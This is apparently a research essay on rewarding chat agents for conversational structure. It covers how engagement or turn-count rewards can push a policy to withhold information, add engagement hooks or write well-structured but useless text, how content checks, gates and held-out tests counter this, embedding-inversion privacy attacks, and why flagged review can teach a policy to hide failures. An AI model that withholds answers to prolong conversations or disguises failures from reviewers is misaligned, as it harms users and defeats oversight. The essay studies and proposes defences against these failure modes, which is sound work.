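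The best service for this user sends fairly frequent messages that identify the right option 73 percent of the time, for a net gain of 0.24. A service paid for attention can get more of it by sending rarer messages that are right 92 percent of the time. The user then waits about 3.6 times as long, and the net gain falls to 0.02. That is still slightly better than guessing, so the user stays. The service's best strategy leaves the user no better off than if they had never used it.

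The user in this example is never lied to and ends up better informed than they would have chosen to be. A developer who graded only the final answers would think the service had improved. When the user is impatient and the sender is more patient, the sender may also benefit from revealing a little early on. According to *Getting the Agent to Wait* (2024), some gradual disclosure at the start lets the sender postpone the rest. A chatbot that gives a useful hint in each reply and saves the main point for later would fit that pattern.

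Hébert and Zhong's result assumes that the sender knows the user's preferences and can send any kind of message. When they restrict the messages, the user can keep some of the benefit, and in some cases all of it. An agent that writes its own messages is less restricted than a feed, so it is closer to the worst case for the user, which strengthens the prediction that rewarding an agent for more turns leads it to withhold information. But the difference is one of degree, because a platform with a vast catalogue also has few restrictions (Kleinberg and colleagues compare it to a party host who can engineer each potato chip), and an agent has limits of its own, such as a KL penalty.

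An agent can also adapt within a session. Feeds do this too, but they learn mostly from what people watch or skip, while an agent can ask a question and read the answer. An agent rewarded for the number of turns could quickly find out whether a particular person responds to flattery, suspense or an argument. The same ability would let it notice that someone is in a hurry. The reward determines how the agent uses what it learns, so adaptation probably makes the effects of a bad reward stronger and harder to see in averages.

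Users benefit from being able to complain in words. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models people trying to steer an algorithm that maximises engagement. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a person's impulsive side controls how long they stay once they engage. People can teach the algorithm what they want by refusing tempting content, but each refusal means giving up something they would have enjoyed.

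Suppose a useful reply is worth 5 to a user and a tempting one is worth 4. If most other users are happy with tempting replies, refusing them benefits only a user who looks more than 5/(5 − 4) = 5 interactions ahead. Less patient users give in, and the algorithm in effect steers them. Now suppose tempting replies hold people's attention for twice as long as useful ones, and users can signal their lack of interest with an effort of 0.5 on the same scale. The required foresight falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. The signal Shirali has in mind is something like an extra click. Typing "just give me the answer" takes about as little effort and is far more specific.

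This weakens the prediction of withholding, but only for faults that users notice and can describe. A reward that counts turns also counts a complaint as a turn. It would favor a proper response if the user would otherwise leave, but it would not discourage the policy from causing the complaint. In Shirali's model, the algorithm likewise uses the signal because it helps predict what will keep the person engaged.

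Finally, a private conversation has no audience. On Facebook, one angry comment could draw replies from many other people and push a divisive post into more feeds, which brought it still more engagement. A chatbot that provokes someone gets a reply only from that person and risks losing them. Provocation may still increase engagement, as BlenderBot's more controversial messages suggest, but probably by less than it did on Facebook. Withholding doesn't depend on an audience, so the models support the prediction of withholding more strongly than the prediction of provocation.

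## Which safeguards help, and what do they cost?

The obvious way to stop a policy from withholding answers or making them up is to reward content as well as form. This loses much of the appeal of structural rewards, because the developer then needs a way to judge content. Rewarding both also works only if the developer combines the two scores carefully.

### Adding, gating and penalising

Suppose a content check scores each reply for accuracy and a structural measure scores its form, both from 0 to 1. A developer could add the two scores. A second option is a gate, which adds the form score only if the content score is at least 0.8. A third is to reward content alone and subtract 0.2 for a specific fault of form, such as repetition. The table shows the rewards for three invented replies under each rule. Only the first reply has the fault.

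| Reply | Content | Form | Sum | Gate | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clumsy | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Inaccurate, smooth | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Accurate, smooth | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Under the sum, the inaccurate reply scores higher than the accurate but clumsy one, because it gains 0.8 on form and loses only 0.6 on content. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, training would multiply the inaccurate reply's odds relative to the clumsy one by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7. The gate and the penalty both rank the accurate reply higher.

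Giving content more weight also helps. If content is scored as right or wrong, and a right answer adds more to the score than form ever can, a wrong reply can never outscore a right one. If content is graded on a scale, no weight fully prevents trading accuracy for form, because a large gain in form will always outweigh a small enough loss of accuracy.

A gate gives the policy no training signal about form until a reply passes the content check. It also increases the reward for fooling that check, because a wrong reply that passes collects the reward for form as well. Han and colleagues' untested idea of counting predicted hearts only for helpful replies is a gate, so it would depend heavily on how hard their helpfulness score is to fool.

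The penalty limits the reward a reply can gain from form to 0.2, but only because it stops applying once the fault is gone. Subtracting (1 − form) from every reply's reward would rank the replies exactly as adding the form score does. A policy may also develop faults that nobody has listed, so Baldo and colleagues kept revising their penalties during training.

Adding a text-based score doesn't necessarily add a content check. Gooding and Grefenstette got their most accurate predictions by combining structure with a language model's analysis of the transcript, but that model estimated the user's satisfaction. A user who believed a false answer could be satisfied, and both parts of the score could be high.

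### Three combined rewards

A study of when to ask questions shows how a charge for form can work alongside a reward for content. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, examined 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant. Over half lacked important information, but the language models they tested asked for it in fewer than 11 percent of those cases. To train a model to ask, they took complete requests and removed information. In one example, a request for a business dinner with a private room became "Palo Alto Japanese food". A simulated user knew the missing details and revealed them only in answer to a relevant question. A finished conversation earned

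coverage − λ × number of questions

Coverage measures how fully the final answer takes into account what the user wanted, with a deduction for unsupported assumptions. If the per-question penalty λ were 0.05, a question would have to raise coverage by more than 0.05 to be worth asking. Each question also earns a bonus for the details it uncovers, capped so that no single question dominates.

Before training, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model asked questions about roughly 2 percent of requests with an unclear aim and roughly 2 percent of those that also lacked details. Training raised these figures to 88 and 91 percent. The trained model asked questions about only 5.2 percent of complete requests, whereas a prompt encouraging questions had raised that figure to 42.8 percent. Coverage on the vaguest requests rose from 0.38 to 0.67 with training. Without the part of the reward that looked ahead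 to the final answer, it reached only 0.60, even though the model uncovered almost as many details per question, so rewarding questions for uncovering details wasn't enough to make them the most useful ones.

An answer can cover everything the user asked for, such as a restaurant with a private room, and still be inaccurate because the restaurant doesn't exist. Training didn't lower the model's scores on six general benchmarks, so there is no sign that it became less accurate. A bigger obstacle is that the reward requires the complete request, which a developer doesn't have when a real user leaves something out. Zhang and colleagues say their results are probably an upper bound, because real users may give partial answers or change the subject.

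What happens without a content check is clearer from the *TRACE* that scores written arguments, by Kim and Yang. They used a classifier to label each sentence of a model's reasoning by its role, such as claim or evidence, following the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument. The structural score depends on whether these roles combine and follow one another sensibly. The full reward was

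2 × correct answer + structure + length

Structure can add at most 1. The length term grows with the number of sentences but stays below 1. With these weights, a wrong answer cannot outscore a correct one, although a well-structured wrong answer still scores higher than a badly structured one.

When Kim and Yang rewarded structure alone, the model's reasoning shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence. When they rewarded structure and length, it wrote well-organised reasoning that was factually irrelevant. Adding the reward for correct answers reduced both problems. They report these results in a few sentences without figures, but the results are direct evidence that a model can learn to write well-structured text with useless content. A KL penalty would have discouraged such large changes, but they trained without one.

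The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 74.8 percent of school maths problems before training, 77.9 percent after training on correctness and length, and 84.7 percent after training on the full reward, which also included structure. That is a large gain, but the model is built on Qwen, a family that has improved even with random rewards, and Kim and Yang didn't include a random reward as a control. The extra gain on a science test, from 57.9 to 59.9 percent, could easily be noise.

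A gate is especially useful in spoken conversation, because a good answer is little use if the system talks over the user to give it. In *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge recordings of both speakers. The model writes one analysis of whether the system's words made sense and another of its timing, such as whether it interrupted or left a long silence. The score is 1 if both the words and the timing were acceptable, and 0 otherwise.

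This model matched the correct labels on 98.5 percent of synthetic test dialogues but only 77 percent of 44 real conversations between people and machines. The best general-purpose models scored 68 percent on the real ones, just four conversations fewer. Chen, Ji and colleagues haven't yet trained a dialogue system on their reward. That would be a harder test, because the system could learn to produce the kinds of conversation the judge wrongly accepts.

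The gate may also make learning slow. If a system got its words right 60 percent of the time and its timing right 50 percent of the time, independently, it would earn a reward in only 30 percent of conversations, and you couldn't tell from a 0 whether the words, the timing or both had failed. The researchers suggest giving separate scores for meaning and timing. That would be more informative, but if a developer added the scores together, good timing could again make up for bad content.

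### Does the feature cause satisfaction?

A structural feature may predict satisfaction without causing it. A developer can test this by varying the feature at random and seeing whether ratings change. Tan and colleagues did this with delays, as did the makers of the Chai app.

The same method could test whether the link between satisfaction and the duration of the model's turns is causal. If it is, ten extra seconds per turn should raise ratings by about 0.18 points. Assuming that ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, an experiment would need about 710 conversations in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. That total of about 1,400 is well below the 2,100 conversations that Gooding and Grefenstette analysed.

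User-side features are harder to test because developers can't randomly assign what a user says next. They can randomise what the agent does, for example whether it repeats a failed suggestion or offers a new one, and record the user's next message and rating. That would show whether repetition lowers satisfaction, but not whether rewarding the policy for getting a different kind of message would raise it.

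Length is also hard to handle because a longer reply has to contain extra words, and ten sentences of useful detail might have the opposite effect on ratings from ten sentences of padding. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) precisely defines a reward free of length bias as one that would give a reply the same score as the version of that reply that would have existed at a different length. Applying this definition still requires someone to decide what that other version would say.

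Other researchers have tried to remove such biases from reward models that read text. *CoLD* (2025) trains an extra model to estimate how much the length of a step in a maths solution affects its score, then removes that effect. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) instead changes the training data. Some pairs of answers differ mainly in one quality that matters. In others, it attaches two answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie, so that the reward model learns not to favour bullet points in an irrelevant answer.

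In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), the average reward predicted for preferred maths answers hardly changed with length, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 across length groups. This is encouraging, but the groups contained different answers. Lengthening and shortening the same answers would be a stronger test.

These methods can protect the content part of a combined reward, but they can't repair a purely structural reward, which would have almost nothing left to measure if it ignored length, pace and distance.

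A feature may be a poor thing to reward even if it causes satisfaction. For example, the delays in Tan and colleagues' study made replies seem more thoughtful without improving them. A randomised test can rule out features that make no difference to users, but it can't show whether a feature helps users or only impresses them.

### Tests that stay out of training

Developers can also keep some content tests out of training and run them as the structural score rises. Baldo and colleagues used an outside benchmark this way with their learned judge. A simple version for a structural reward would be a fixed set of questions with known answers.

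The developer should break down the results by the form of the reply. If accuracy falls overall but not among replies of the same length, the policy has probably just moved to a length at which it was already less reliable, and changing the length reward might be enough. If accuracy falls within each length, something else has gone wrong. The test needs about 1,500 questions at each stage to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 65 to 60 percent, or somewhat fewer if every stage uses the same questions. A developer who keeps whichever version scores best is also optimising for the test, so a second set of questions is worth holding back.

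Accuracy tests would miss a true answer that ends with a teaser. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that might catch it. The benchmark covers nine kinds of unwanted social behaviour, including flattery and "engagement hooks". A hook is any tactic that prolongs the conversation, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. The researchers selected or rewrote 969 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Each message has a list of behaviours it might bring out, which makes 3,147 checks in total. A language model judges the replies.

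Among 26 models, the share of failed checks ranged from 67.3 percent for xAI's Grok-3 to 13.8 percent for Grok-4.7, released 19 months later. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score higher than Grok-4.7 on general benchmarks but failed more checks (28.6 and 19.2 percent). The ranking barely changed when a different language model did the judging.

To audit a structural reward, a developer could run the benchmark on the same model before and after training and look at engagement hooks separately, because a change might not show in the overall rate. Claude Opus 5.5 failed slightly fewer checks overall than its predecessor, but its rate of failing to disclose that it was an AI rose by 16.3 points.

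The benchmark checks for hooks only on messages where at least one of three older models used one in its reply, so a new policy could use hooks elsewhere without being penalised. Huang and colleagues also have 229 longer conversations, which they keep private so that developers can't train on them, but these have only two to five turns. The user's messages in them were originally written to ChatGPT, so they don't react to the model being tested. The benchmark therefore can't measure whether a hook keeps anyone talking, or whether a policy draws someone in over dozens of turns. A failed check means the model did something that earlier research links to risk, but it doesn't show that a user was harmed.

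### How private is a distance?

Whether a structural reward protects privacy depends on what the company keeps. Deleting the text but storing its embeddings protects privacy only weakly, because attackers can often turn an embedding back into text. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained one model to guess a text from its embedding and another to correct the guess by comparing the guess's embedding with the original embedding.

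Against an OpenAI encoder, this attack recovered 47.4 percent of health-related prompts and 24.5 percent of general ones, word for word apart from capitals and spacing. Against an older open encoder, it recovered 14.8 and 11.1 percent. Training the attack on the OpenAI encoder took about two and a half days on five graphics cards. All the prompts were 60 to 80 characters long, and the health prompts may have been easier to recover because many used stock phrasing. The results may not carry over to long messages, but many chat messages are about this short.

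An attacker may not need to train a separate model for each encoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a method that works on any encoder, and reports that it leaked sensitive information from Enron emails at a rate above 80 percent. Adding random noise to stored embeddings makes standard attacks less accurate, but *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) develops an attack for noisy embeddings.

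Distances reveal much less. *Do Not Return Similarity* (2019), a paper on face recognition, shows that an attacker can work out a hidden n-dimensional embedding from its distances to n known ones. In the kettle example, a distance of 0.134 from a known point at 0° leaves two possibilities, 30° and −30°, and the distance from a second known point would usually rule one out. But the OpenAI encoder uses 1,536 dimensions, and a conversation in the TRACE data has at most ten turns, so even an attacker who knew all the model's replies would have far too few distances to calculate the embedding of the user's message.

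An attacker could still use stored distances to check guesses about what a user wrote. If the distance between a known reply and the user's next message is 0.4312, the attacker could embed a list of suspected messages and see which ones give that number. TRACE's features are mostly averages, extremes and trends, which make this harder but may not prevent it in a short conversation.

Adding noise can also protect distances, but it makes them less accurate. In *ScoreShield*, Razeghi and Rahimi (2026) study services that release similarity scores, which can reveal whether a particular record is in a database. They add noise to satisfy differential privacy, a guarantee that replacing one record hardly changes the probability of any result, and then move out-of-range scores back into range. By their formula, a fairly strict guarantee (ε = 1, δ = 0.00001) for one similarity score requires noise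 with a standard deviation of about 9.9. The original score lies between −1 and 1, so the noisy score would be useless for rewarding a single conversation. A weaker guarantee would need less noise.

A company protects its users when it computes structural features at the end of each conversation and then deletes the text and embeddings. But calling this approach "inherently privacy-preserving" is too strong, because even lengths and timings can reveal information about a conversation. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack that infers the topic of an encrypted chat from the sizes of the data packets and the gaps between them.

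### Oversight without the text

Deleting the text also removes the evidence that a reward is working. Suppose two conversations have the same number of turns, similar pauses and steadily falling distances between question and answer. In one, the model worked out what was wrong with the user's printer, while in the other it learned to echo the user's wording more closely each time. An overseer who has only these measurements can't tell the conversations apart, and the reward would score them similarly. More structural data would help only until the policy learned to reproduce those patterns too.

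Tests on the developer's own questions avoid this conflict because they use nobody's private messages. They don't show how the policy treats real users, though, so reviewers would also need to read some users' conversations with their consent. The sample needn't be huge. If 1 percent of conversations contain a problem, 300 chosen at random have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. But people who consent may use the system differently from people who don't, particularly for sensitive subjects.

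### Flagging instead of rewarding

Gooding and Grefenstette also propose using TRACE as a diagnostic tool, which seems safer. People would use the structural score to choose which conversations to read, and it would never enter the reward. Training would then not directly reinforce the policy for faking a good score.

The score's published accuracy is high enough to help reviewers find bad conversations. Suppose 10 percent of conversations are bad, and the score ranks a bad conversation below an ordinary one 68 percent of the time. If the scores of both kinds follow bell curves of equal width, about 24 percent of the worst-scoring tenth will be bad. Reviewers who read only that tenth would find bad conversations more than twice as often as by reading at random, but would miss about three-quarters of them. They would probably miss calm, confident answers that are false, so they should also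 read some conversations at random.

Flagging takes reviewers' time and reduces users' privacy, since conversations that go badly may well be among the most personal. Flags can also turn back into a reward if a company releases whichever version of a model produces the fewest, because it is then selecting for structure, much as OpenAI selected for return visits.

Training on the reviewers' verdicts is safer because reviewers judge content, but it could still teach the policy to avoid being flagged. If only flagged conversations can lower the reward, the policy can raise its average by making its failures look ordinary. Cursor fixed a similar problem by counting broken tool calls as failures instead of discarding them. A flagging system could do the equivalent by including verdicts on randomly chosen conversations, weighted to represent all unflagged conversations.
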